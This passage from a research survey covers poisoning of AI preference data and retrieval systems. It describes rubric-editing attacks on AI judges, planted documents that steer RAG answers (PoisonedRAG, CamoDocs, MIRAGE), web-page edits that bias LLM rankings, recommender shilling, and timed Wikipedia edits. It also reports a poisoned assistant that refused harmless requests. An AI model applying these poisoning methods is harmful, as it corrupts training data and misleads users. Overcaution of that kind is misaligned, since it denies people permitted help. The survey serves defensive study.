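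Human judges, like AI judges, can miss false labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two answers and then explain their choice. Sometimes the page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they missed 91% of these swaps. Of fifteen AI judges in a similar test, nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted between 4% and 33% of the false choices. Judges were more likely to accept a false choice when their original preference was weak.

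Close comparisons can also do more damage when their labels are wrong. When Wu trained a small reward model with 30% of the labels flipped, flipping the closest pairs reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% for the clearest pairs. But the DPO attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues worked best on pairs where a clean model strongly favoured the chosen answer. Wu's experiment targeted a general loss of signal and Pathmanathan's targeted a backdoor, so neither ranking of pairs necessarily applies to every attack.

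*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete experiment of this kind, which follows a change in a judge's instructions through to a trained assistant. The attacker can edit the rubric, the written criteria that the judge applies, but not the answers or the judge itself. An automated search looked for rubrics that kept the judge accurate on a benchmark while making it less accurate on a second set of comparisons. In one harmlessness test, the judge's accuracy rose from 69% to 71% on the benchmark but fell from 83% to 55% on the second set. People and language models tended to rate the edited rubrics above the originals.

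The researchers then used the judge's labels to train assistants with DPO. On the second set of prompts, assistants trained with the edited rubrics beat those trained with the original ones in only 40% of comparisons for helpfulness and 42% for harmlessness. One edited rubric rewarded brevity so strongly that the assistant gave one-word answers when a short explanation would have been better. Another treated refusal as the safest choice, and the assistant began refusing harmless requests.

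Showing the judge correctly labelled examples barely helped. In the harmlessness test where accuracy had fallen by 28 percentage points, it still fell by 25 points with these examples and by 26 with a majority vote of three judges. Checking the rubric against a second benchmark made no difference in that test but roughly halved the drop in accuracy in both helpfulness tests.

Most outsiders can't edit a developer's rubric, but they may be able to influence it indirectly, because developers increasingly let language models refine rubrics from labelled examples. Ding and colleagues took comparisons that the judge had decided correctly, marked them as errors, and gave them to the model that rewrote the rubrics. The model wasn't told about the attack and tried to fix the supposed errors. The full attack also controlled which rubric to keep, which an outsider normally couldn't do. But a simpler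 method that only showed the model such examples still reduced the judge's accuracy in the same harmlessness test from 83% to 59%, while its benchmark accuracy fell by two points.

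## Experiments that plant documents in search and retrieval collections

An attacker can also publish a page and wait for an AI judge, or a model that writes candidate answers, to retrieve it. Researchers have tested this kind of attack mainly on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which answer users' questions from retrieved documents. Their experiments test whether a planted document changes the answer, but none of them builds preference pairs or trains a model on the results.

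### What a planted document has to achieve

Modern retrieval usually relies on embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores the embedding E(d) of every document d. When a query q arrives, it computes E(q) and ranks the documents by similarity, often the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (|E(q)| |E(d)|)

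The system gives the language model the question and the k documents with the highest scores, where k is often five or ten. If k is 5 and the fifth-best honest document scores 0.71, a planted document that scores 0.72 replaces it. This condition doesn't depend directly on the size of the collection, so a single planted document can be retrieved from among millions. But a larger collection tends to hold more close matches, which raises the score the planted document needs.

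Retrieval alone isn't enough, because the model also has to adopt the planted claim:

success rate = share of queries that retrieve the document × share of those in which the model adopts its claim

The two requirements can conflict. Copying the expected question into a document makes it more similar to the query, but it also leaves an obvious mark that a filter can detect, and it doesn't make the claim more convincing.

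### From strings of odd words to ordinary articles

*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attack that targets only retrieval. The attack replaces words in a passage one at a time, using the embedding model's gradients to move the passage closer to many queries at once. It requires access to the embedding model and produces unnatural text. In *MIRAGE* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues repeated the attack with a substitute embedding model. Retrieval returned the passages for 66% of biomedical questions, but the answering model adopted the false claim in only 38% of those cases. A detector based on GPT-4o mini flagged 86% of the passages.

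PoisonedRAG, which Wei Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, is designed to meet both requirements. In its simpler version, the attacker puts the target question at the top of a document, followed by a passage that a language model wrote to support a false answer. The attacker must know the question but doesn't need access to the retrieval system.

A few planted texts can be enough to produce a false answer, even in a very large collection. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted ten texts per question in three full collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million documents. The planted texts for 100 questions made up 0.01% to 0.04% of each collection. The PoisonedRAG attack produced the false answer in 41% to 69% of cases against five of the seven defences they tried. A simple check for documents that contain the question reduced this rate to below 12%.

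More recent attacks avoid copying the question, use a single document, or work without knowing what users will ask. The table compares them.

| Attack | Does the attacker know the question? | Planted documents | Genuine documents in the collection | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamoDocs | Yes | 10 per question | 2.7 to 8.8 million | 25% to 63%, averaged over seven defences |
| ToxicRAG | Yes | 1 per question, 100 in total | 115 to 9,139 | 61% to 91%, no defences |
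| MIRAGE, one fact | No | 1 | 2,110 to 40,100 | 59% to 96%, no defences |
| MIRAGE, many facts | No | 1 | 2,110 to 40,100 | 16% to 19%, no defences |

Jung and colleagues leave the question out of their documents, each of which combines accurate material on the subject with material that supports the false answer. Software then swaps words in the accurate part to move the ten documents' embeddings further apart, because some defences look for tight clusters. The attack also worked on newer commercial models, with average success rates of 62% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

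However, the swapped words make the text hard to read. The researchers tried to limit this by preferring words that kept perplexity low, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. This cut the average perplexity from 739 to 401, but the sample they print is still garbled. A person who opened the page would notice at once, but an automated pipeline might process it without anyone reading it.

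*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead presents the false answer as news. Each planted document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly made it outdated, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. However, the high success rates come from very small collections. For one dataset, the researchers mixed 100 planted documents with 115 to 127 genuine ones, so nearly half the collection was poisoned. The results are therefore better evidence about persuasion than about retrieval.

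In tests on the same dataset, a PoisonedRAG document ranked first for 90% of questions, but the attack changed only 30% to 46% of answers. A ToxicRAG document ranked first for 47% of questions, and the attack changed 86% to 91% of answers. The ranking figures count any planted document, including those written for other questions, but the gap is large enough to show that a high rank doesn't guarantee that a document will change the answer.

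Chen and colleagues do not assume that the attacker knows the question. Their attacker starts from a genuine document and has a language model generate questions that different readers might ask about it, from novices to sceptics to experts. The model works these questions into an altered version of the document, then revises it repeatedly using feedback from substitute retrieval and answering models. The test questions come from the original datasets, and the attacker never sees them.

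The paper's adoption rates count only cases in which retrieval returned the planted document, so the overall success rate is lower. For single biomedical facts, retrieval returned the document 75.7% of the time and GPT-4o mini then adopted the false claim 78.3% of the time, for an overall success rate of 59%. The same calculation gives 95.5% for financial reports and 75% for news events.

When one document had to mislead on all the main facts in its source, overall success fell to between 16% and 19%. A single planted page is therefore much better suited to changing one specific claim than to slanting a whole subject, which would probably take many pages.

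The researchers also tried two cases on a stronger system, GPT-5 in its thinking mode, by putting a page from a staged news site among its search results. In one case, the model cited the site alongside official sources and repeated the site's invented legal detail. In the other, its answer followed the site's false account of a plane crash over the Reuters report, which it described as an early version of events. Two hand-picked cases can't establish a success rate, and they don't show whether the page would have ranked highly in a real search, because the researchers supplied it directly.

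### How far a false passage moves an answer

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) isolated the second requirement in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* by giving documents directly to six language models, without a retrieval step. They used 27 questions about general health, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, and 22 about COVID-19 treatments. Human assessors had already marked real web pages on each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added several kinds of machine-written misinformation. The most effective kind was text that a language model had written from scratch to defend the wrong answer.

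The table shows how often the answers agreed with the medical evidence when the question was neutrally worded.

| Document supplied | General health, GPT-4.1 | General health, GPT-5 | COVID-19, GPT-4.1 | COVID-19, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| Helpful page | 98% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful page | 38% | 43% | 70% | 80% |
| Fabricated text | 4% | 3% | 19% | 31% |

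On general health questions, one fabricated document almost eliminated correct answers from models that had usually answered correctly without any document. The models resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better, perhaps because their developers gave that subject more attention in safety training. If so, obscure subjects are easier targets. Earlier sections reached the same conclusion because obscure subjects have fewer honest comparisons to counteract the attack.

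Adding one accurate document only partly restores accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered 1.7% of general health questions correctly when it was given only a fabricated document and the question was worded to favour the truth. Adding an accurate document raised this to 39% when the accurate document came first and 45% when it came second. The model was still wrong more than half the time, even though the evidence was evenly split and the wording favoured the correct answer.

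When a model receives a larger set of passages, its accuracy depends heavily on the balance between helpful and fabricated ones. GPT-4.1 often reached 100% accuracy when eight of ten passages were helpful, but it answered about 4% of the general health questions correctly when eight came from fabricated texts, even with favourable wording.

Amirshahi and colleagues also let a standard ranking model choose the ten passages. On general health, about 94% of its choices came from the machine-written misinformation, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions fell to 13%. Their collection held six machine-written documents for every helpful one, so machine-written misinformation already made up about 77% of the documents before ranking. They call retrieval the main bottleneck, and the ranking model did make the imbalance worse, but an attacker on the open web would first have to outnumber the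 honest pages to that extent.

### An illustration with preference labels

These results suggest how a planted document could corrupt preference data, although nobody has measured it. Suppose a developer has 100,000 prompts with one pair of answers each, and 200 of the prompts concern a certain topic. An AI judge looks up evidence before choosing the better answer, as some judges in the Skywork pipeline did. Retrieval returns the planted document for 90% of the prompts on the topic, and the judge follows it in 80% of those cases. Then

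corrupted pairs = 200 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 144

The 144 corrupted pairs make up 0.14% of the dataset but 72% of the 200 pairs on the topic. If only those 200 pairs affect the topic's scores, the reward model learns to score the false answer higher by log(144/56) ≈ 0.94. A random sample of 100 pairs from the full dataset would have about a 13% chance of including a corrupted pair.

The calculation assumes that one answer in every pair agrees with the planted claim and the other contradicts it, and that the judge would otherwise label all 200 pairs correctly. Real answers will often agree on the claim or not mention it. If only 50 of the 200 pairs differ on the claim, the attack corrupts 36 pairs. That is 18% of all pairs on the topic but still 72% of those that differ on the claim, so the attack would corrupt fewer labels without being weaker on the claim it targets.

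The attacker needs to corrupt a majority of the relevant pairs to reverse the preference. If the document is retrieved for 90% of the pairs, the judge has to follow it in more than 56% of those cases. At Chen and colleagues' 59% overall success rate for single biomedical facts, the attacker would corrupt about 119 of the 200 pairs, a narrow majority. At their 19% rate for a document covering many facts, the attacker would corrupt 38, and the other 162 would still favor the truthful answer. Both rates come from a model answering questions, and a judge that compares two complete answers might be easier or harder to mislead.

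Adding judges helps only if they don't all depend on the same page. With three judges who each follow the planted document 80% of the time, independently of one another, the majority follows it with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The number of corrupted pairs then rises from 144 to about 161. A majority vote makes the more likely outcome even more likely, so it would reduce the number of corrupted pairs if each judge followed the document less than half the time. It would also help if only one of the three judges searched the web and the other two chose the right answer.

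Restricting retrieval to trusted sources would block a page on an unknown site, but it would offer less protection if a trusted source accepts public contributions. Removing duplicates would do little because the attack needs only one document and the corrupted pairs have different prompts and answers. It would help more against an attacker who plants many near-copies to crowd out legitimate pages.

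The question-answering experiments more closely match pipelines in which a model writes the chosen answer from search results, as in the traditional Chinese medicine dataset. In such a pipeline, a planted document that changed 72% of the answers on a topic would put its claim into that share of the chosen answers and few of the rejected ones.

### Defences at the retrieval stage

One proposed defence is to retrieve more documents, so that honest ones dilute the planted one. In Chen and colleagues' biomedical test, the answering model did become less likely to adopt the false claim as the number of documents rose. But retrieval also became more likely to include the planted document, and the two effects cancelled out:

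| Documents retrieved | Planted document included | Claim adopted when included | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

More evidence helps when it adds documents that state the right answer. With five documents retrieved, raising the number of correct documents in the collection from one to five reduced adoption of the false answer from 78% to 63%. Planting five false documents instead of one raised it to 90%.

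Filters for suspicious text work mainly against crude attacks. Chen and colleagues found that their documents had about the same perplexity as genuine ones, and the GPT-4o mini detector caught only 2.6% of them. Paraphrasing each retrieved document before the model reads it lowered adoption by just four percentage points, which is unsurprising because a good paraphrase preserves a false claim.

Jung and colleagues compared seven defences on the same questions. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

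| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove documents that contain the question | 8% | 75% |
| Divide-and-Vote | 55% | 59% |
| RobustRAG | 53% | 53% |
| Isolation Forest, a detector of statistical outliers | 62% | 76% |
| Language model that screens for malicious text | 60% | 71% |
| Second model that ranks the documents again | 62% | 62% |
| TrustRAG | 8% | 29% |

RobustRAG has the language model answer from each retrieved passage separately, then combines the answers. If one of five passages is false and the other four each contain the right answer, the false answer is outvoted four to one. The defense depends on fewer than half of the retrieved passages being malicious, and an attacker who plants ten documents per question can break that condition. It should do better against a single planted document, but neither Lu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested their one-document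 attacks against it.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes other weaknesses of voting. Each honest passage has to answer the question on its own, and retrieval has to find enough of them. If three of the four honest passages are on the right subject but don't contain the answer, the fourth ties with the one poisoned passage. The language model also has to run once per passage, which would be expensive for a developer who labels millions of pairs.

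Their own two defences act earlier, on the ranking. RAGPart cuts each document into N fragments, computes an embedding for each, and averages the embeddings of every group of k fragments. It runs a separate search with each set of averages and passes the documents that appear most often in the results to the language model. With three fragments in groups of two, there are three searches. If an attacker has inserted text into one fragment to attract a query, averaging halves that fragment's weight in two of the groups, and the third group doesn't contain it.

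RAGMask retrieves more documents than it needs and hides one short stretch of each at a time. If v is the document's similarity to the query and v′ is the similarity with that stretch hidden, the software keeps the stretch only when

v′ + δ > v

where δ is a tolerance that the developer sets. With δ = 0.05, a drop from 0.80 to 0.78 is acceptable, but a drop to 0.50 suggests that a few words were responsible for the match, so the software deletes them. It then ranks the shortened documents again and keeps the best.

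Across two collections, four kinds of attack and four embedding models, both defences consistently lowered the share of queries that retrieved a planted document. Pathmanathan and colleagues didn't measure how many final answers changed. Their attacks made irrelevant documents retrievable by adding text to them or paraphrasing them to match the query. A false article that discusses the topic throughout has no single fragment or phrase that accounts for its rank, so both defences may well have less effect on it. The researchers acknowledge that RAGPart's vote isn't guaranteed to exclude a planted document, because the document can appear often enough to be selected without ever ranking first.

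TrustRAG removes documents whose embeddings form an unusually tight cluster, then removes those that conflict with the language model's internal knowledge. It was the strongest defence against CamoDocs, but it can discard much legitimate evidence. Jung and colleagues tested this on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that no model could have learned about in training. With no attack under way, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, close to the 3% that the model achieved without any documents. On HotpotQA, where the model could answer many questions from its training, accuracy fell only from 49% to 44%.

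An AI judge needs retrieval most on subjects its training covered poorly, such as recent events and obscure products. A filter that relies on what the judge learned in training is least useful on these subjects, and a filter that deletes most of the evidence leaves too little to support a reliable judgment.

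## Evidence from recommender systems

Websites have used their users' ratings to recommend films and products since the 1990s. This gives sellers a reason to submit false ratings, so recommender systems have a much longer record of attack and defence than preference training. Some of the attacks took place on live services.

### How fake profiles raise one film

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. In the invented example below, Ana hasn't seen a new film that Ben and Carla disliked.

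| User | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | New film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | ? |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fake user | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, give a standard formula for the missing rating:

p(u, i) = r̄_u + Σ w(u, v) · (r(v, i) − r̄_v) / Σ |w(u, v)|

Here r(v, i) is user v's rating of film i, r̄_v is v's average rating, and w(u, v) is the correlation between the ratings of u and v. The sums run over the users most similar to u who have rated the film. Ben's correlation with Ana is 0.8 and Carla's is 0.9. Both rated the new film 0.8 points below their own averages, so Ana's predicted rating is also 0.8 points below her average of 3, or 2.2.

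The fake user gives each older film its average rating, rounded to a whole number, and gives the new film a 5. This profile's ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with Ana's, and its rating of the new film is 1.6 points above its own average. One such profile raises Ana's predicted rating to 3.0, and three raise it to 3.7. If all of her most similar users were fake, the prediction would reach 4.6. The attacker needs to know only the films' average ratings, which many sites publish, and nothing about Ana.

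Lam and Riedl added between 25 and 100 fake users to a dataset from the film site MovieLens, which had 7,463 users and about a million ratings. The fake users gave top marks to 22 target films. With 25 fake users, or 0.3% of all accounts, the predicted ratings of the target films rose by an average of 1.0 on a five-point scale. With 100 fake users, the average number of target films in a user's top 40 recommendations rose from 0.57 to about 11.5.

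A second algorithm was much more resistant. It predicts Ana's rating from her own ratings of similar films:

p(u, i) = Σ s(i, j) · r(u, j) / Σ |s(i, j)|

where s(i, j) measures how similarly users rate films i and j. Fake users can change which films count as similar, but their own 5s never enter the average. With 100 of them, the number of target films in the average top 40 rose only from 0.24 to 0.52. By contrast, basing the first algorithm's predictions on 500 similar users instead of 20 made it slightly easier to attack.

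With the first algorithm, films with few ratings were the easiest to push into the top 40. The site's average prediction error rose by at most 0.023 points, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy could miss the attack. Poisoned reward models likewise kept their accuracy on ordinary pairs. However, each fake user had rated all 3,404 films, which would have been easy to spot. Lam and Riedl also searched MovieLens for real attempts to promote new films and found no evidence of any.

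### Attacks designed for particular algorithms

Later attackers tailored their fake ratings to the recommendation algorithm. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) targeted matrix factorisation, which represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers. It predicts a user's rating of an item by multiplying the matching entries in their two lists and adding the results. Every user's predicted rating for an item depends on that item's list, much as a reward model's scores for many prompts depend on the same parameters.

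Suppose each list has only one number, u for a user and v for an item, and ratings run from −2 to 2. Leaving out the usual penalty on large numbers, the best value for the item is

v = Σ u · rating / Σ u²

If ten real users with u = 1 rate the item −1, then v = −1. If five fake users, whose other ratings also give them u = 1, then each rate it 2, the sum in the numerator becomes −10 + 10 and v rises to 0. The item is now neutral instead of disliked, even for people who have never rated it.

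Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the algorithm and all the data, and used gradients to choose the most effective fake ratings. In their first version, the fake users rated randomly chosen films, and a statistical test could distinguish them from real users, who favour popular films. A second version penalised ratings that strayed from normal behaviour. The test then found no significant difference, and the attack was only slightly less effective. This is weak evidence that the fake users would be hard to detect, because it comes from a single test that considered only which films each user had rated.

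Fang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a system that links users to the items they have rated. The system simulates a random walk that starts from one user, follows these links and sometimes jumps back to the start. It then recommends the items the walk visits most, leaving out those the user has already rated. A fake user who rates both well-connected items and the item the attacker wants to promote creates new routes to that item.

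One attack on a recommender system used one fake user for every 100 real ones and showed an unpopular item to about 580 times as many people as before. The multiple is this large partly because almost nobody had been seeing the item. In one comparison, an unpopular item reached only 0.4% of users after the attack.

They then tried the same fake users on a matrix factorisation system, without adapting them to it. The table shows how often a randomly chosen target item appeared in real users' top ten recommendations.

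| Dataset | No attack | 0.5% fake users | 1% fake users | 5% fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens films | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Amazon videos | 0.01% | 3.4% | 41.6% | 58.5% |

The same share of fake users had almost no effect on the film dataset but a very large effect on Amazon videos. Fang and colleagues suspect that the film dataset was less affected because it has more ratings per item. Careful design of the fake profiles mattered very little on Amazon videos, where fake users with random ratings reached 41.4% at the 1% level. These results support the earlier argument that the amount of honest data about the target matters more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

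Fang, Gong and Liu later made attacks on matrix factorisation more efficient. Their attack, described in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (2020), first identifies the real users with the most influence on a target item's recommendations. Other researchers have since designed attacks for recommenders based on deep neural networks.

### Live tests and the trade in fake views

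Some recommenders use people's visits instead of their ratings. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, exploited the lists of related items on such sites. These systems count how often people visit two items in the same session. On YouTube, the similarity of two videos is roughly

similarity(i, j) = joint visits / (views of i × views of j)

Suppose a video has 1,000 views, and the last video on its related list has 500 views and 50 joint visits with it. Their similarity is 50 / (1,000 × 500), or 0.0001. A video with only 20 views could overtake the last one on the list with three fake joint visits, because 3 / (1,003 × 23) is about 0.00013. Dividing by popularity stops the biggest videos from dominating every list, but it also makes obscure ones easy to promote. Sites can limit this by requiring a minimum number of views before they recommend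 an item.

Yang, Gong and Cai used the attack to change recommendations on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They added fake joint visits, waited two to three days, checked the recommendations and repeated the process for about three weeks. An attacker can estimate hidden settings, such as the minimum view count, by creating a test item and adding visits until it starts to appear in recommendations. The researchers suggest that sites count visits only from registered users, use tests to block automated visitors, and publish rounded view counts to give attackers less information.

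Sellers have used a similar method for profit. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (2021) examines attackers who use fake clicks to link their products to popular ones, so that shoppers who view the popular products also see theirs. The paper's detector worked well on data from real online shops.

Attackers can also buy fake attention. For *Identifying Fraudulently Promoted Online Videos* (2014), Bulakh, Dunn and Gupta took part in the market for YouTube promotion and collected more than 3,300 fraudulently promoted videos and 500 automated profiles that promoted them. Such services therefore existed, but a sample collected this way can't show what share of all videos they promoted.

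*Doing data science with platforms crumbs* (2022) gives a better idea of scale. It tracks the views that YouTube removed as fake from a thousand French channels over a year and a half. Most of the channels and more than half of the videos lost some views this way. YouTube's definition of fake covers any view it considers artificial or illegitimate, so the channels that lost views had not necessarily bought them.

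YouTube made most of these corrections relatively late in a video's life. The final view counts were still related to the number of fake views even after YouTube subtracted them, possibly because the inflated counts had attracted real viewers in the meantime. A similar delay could affect preference data built from public votes. A developer who copied the votes before a site removed the fake ones would keep the false preferences, and even a corrected count might include real votes that the fake ones had attracted.

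### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders are themselves language models. They give each item a short code and write the code of the item a user is likely to want next. In *AlignPoison*, published in October, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who can add fake shopping or viewing histories to such a system's training data and ask it for recommendations, but can't see how it works inside.

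Each fake history ends with a popular item, the trigger, followed by the item the attacker wants to promote. The attacker also chooses the earlier items, favouring those that the system often recommends and that would already lead it to suggest the trigger next, so that the fake histories resemble common ones.

The researchers trained a recommender based on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the promoted item appeared in the top ten after the trigger.

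| Dataset | Random earlier items, 0.5% poison | Chosen earlier items, 0.5% poison | Random earlier items, 1% poison | Chosen earlier items, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 19.9 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

In one case, the trigger was a digital caliper and the promoted item was a metal clamp. The clamp was not among the clean model's first 50 suggestions, but it came first after the attack. Recommendations for histories that didn't end in a trigger stayed about as good as before.

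As with planted pairs on a narrow topic, a small share of poison can have a large effect here because all of it concerns one trigger. If real customers buy many different things after the trigger, the promoted item easily becomes the most common next choice. When the fake histories did not include the trigger, 1% poison increased how often the item appeared after the trigger by only 0.1 points for industrial products.

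AlignPoison changes the training data, whereas a seller can influence a language model's recommendations without any training, by editing a web page. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (July 2026), Caville, Kayser and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 for ranked lists, such as the best hotels in a city. They saved the web pages the models found, altered one to favour a certain business, and gave the whole set back to the models. Another language model revised the edits up to 20 times based on the results.

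The chosen business came first in 62 of 124 trials and in none of the 160 control runs with the original pages. When the researchers reused the 62 successful edits in new sessions, the business came first in 94% of runs with Haiku and 58% with Sonnet. The trials covered only four queries, and the researchers supplied the edited page directly, so they didn't test whether it would appear in a live search.

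False claims and ready-made rankings in the visible text succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions telling the model how to rank the businesses succeeded in 2 of 12. A filter that looks for instructions could therefore miss the more effective attack. If a developer used such a model as an AI judge with web access, similar claims might influence its preference labels, but Caville and colleagues tested only recommendations.

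### Detection and limits on influence

Detectors have both missed fake users and flagged real ones. Fang and colleagues trained a classifier on 150 real users and 150 fake ones, using features such as how far a user's ratings are from each item's average. The fake users in training came from the same attack the classifier would later face, an advantage a real site might not have.

On Amazon videos with 1% fake users, the classifier missed 22% of the fake users and wrongly flagged 7.3% of real ones. For every 1,000 real users and 10 fake ones, it would remove about 73 real users and 8 fake ones, so nine in ten removed users would be real. The attack made the target item appear about 33 times as often as it would have without an attack, and still about 25 times as often after this filtering. When 5% of users were fake, the classifier missed half of them.

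Newer attacks can be harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues tried an established detector of fake users, set to flag 1% of real users. It caught between 0% and 1.2% of the attacker's profiles, about as many as random flagging would catch.

A site can instead limit how much one account can change a prediction. If Ana's prediction depends equally on 20 similar users, replacing one honest user with a fake one raises it by (1.6 + 0.8) / 20 = 0.12 points. An attacker with 20 fake accounts could still raise it from 2.2 to 4.6. Registration checks can help by making accounts harder to create.

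Li and colleagues suggest training several models on different samples of the data to reduce an attacker's influence. Splitting the data into separate groups can guarantee a limit on that influence. Suppose each account belongs to only one of 101 groups, and a separate model trained on each group votes on which of two items to recommend. One fake account can then change at most one vote. If the result without fake accounts would be 60 to 41, nine fake accounts could at worst make it 51 to 50, which leaves the winner unchanged, but ten could change the winner.

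The guarantee requires training each model on less data. With the 7,463 MovieLens users, each group would have about 74 people, which may be too few for good recommendations. Even if the models were unanimous, the result could withstand only 50 fake accounts, half the number in Lam and Riedl's largest attack. A developer could divide preference data by author in the same way. But if an AI judge had read the same planted web page while labelling pairs in every group, that page could affect all the votes. The developer would therefore also have to separate the sources that influenced each label.

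Lam and Riedl recommend the simpler measure of giving new or obscure items some initial ratings from trusted people, such as professional critics. The equivalent for preference training would be to add trusted comparisons on subjects with little honest data. The developer would have to predict which subjects an attacker might choose.

### How far the comparison with preference training holds

Recommender systems and preference training both combine easily collected judgements from people the developer doesn't know. The Stanford dataset and Meta's chatbot pipeline come closest to a recommender because they use public votes or users' reactions directly. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots by votes are vulnerable for the same reason. People sell fake views, so someone could plausibly buy votes to influence a preference dataset if the result were valuable enough.

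A recommender that uses only ratings doesn't check whether a film is good, so a fake 5 counts as much as a sincere one. In pipelines where human annotators or AI judges compare two answers, an attacker who controls only the text faces an extra obstacle, because the annotators or judges have to prefer the attacker's answer.

Almost all of the recommender attacks promote a particular item, which resembles slanting a language model towards one brand. They therefore provide little evidence about changes to broader values, such as what a model treats as fair. Unlike recommenders, language models generalise across prompts, which can spread an attack to related subjects but lets honest examples on those subjects counteract it.

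Attackers usually get feedback much faster from recommenders than from models trained on preference data. Yang, Gong and Cai could check their results every two or three days, whereas someone who poisons preference data may wait months for a new model and then be unable to tell what caused a change in its answers. In tests by Caville and colleagues, only 12 of 124 trials succeeded on the first attempt, but 62 succeeded within 20 attempts. An attacker could practise on an open model, but images that Jian and Yang altered for one model were less effective on others.

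Slow retraining also makes mistakes harder to correct. A site that finds a fake account can delete the account's ratings and recalculate its recommendations. A language model keeps what it learned from a bad preference pair until the developer retrains it, and other developers may already have copied the pair into their own datasets.

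## Observed manipulation of deployed systems

People have changed chatbots' answers by publishing web pages, and large amounts of government propaganda have entered training data. Reactions from ordinary users have also helped change the behaviour of a widely used chatbot. None of the cases below is a confirmed attack on preference examples, but several involve material that developers also use to build such examples.

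### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker can already alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two cheap ways to get that access but did not use them to poison any data.

The first attack exploits image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions, so users have to download the images themselves. When a domain name in the list expires, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. In 2023 an attacker could have spent $60 to control 0.01% of the about 400 million images in LAION-400M.

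The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and returned an error message to every request. Their logs showed more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of cases.

The second method relies on the snapshots of Wikipedia that many dataset builders use. Wikipedia's software starts a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and copies the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. An attacker can therefore estimate when it will reach a given article:

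t_new ≈ s_new + (t_old − s_old)

If the last snapshot copied an article nine hours after starting, the next one will probably do the same. These estimates were mostly accurate to within about half an hour. A false edit made just before the article is copied stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live site.

Carlini and colleagues estimated from past records, without making any edits, that at least 6.5% of well-timed edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Limits on how often one person can edit would make a large attack harder, but an attacker targeting a single article could try again at every snapshot.

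The same method could affect preference pairs built from Wikipedia edits, such as Anthropic's. If a developer treats the later version of an article as the better one, a snapshot taken between a false edit and its removal would make the false text the chosen answer. A developer with the full edit history could see that an editor later removed the false text.

After the researchers warned the datasets' maintainers, six of the ten datasets added digital fingerprints, which let downloaders reject any image that has changed. But downloaders who use them also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

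### Websites that may be written for AI systems

The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models through the web is the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) puts its output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, though this motive is an inference. Researchers call targeting chatbots in this way LLM grooming.

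In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had used obscure questions and counted answers that flagged the claims as disinformation. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers, of which only 21 supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim.

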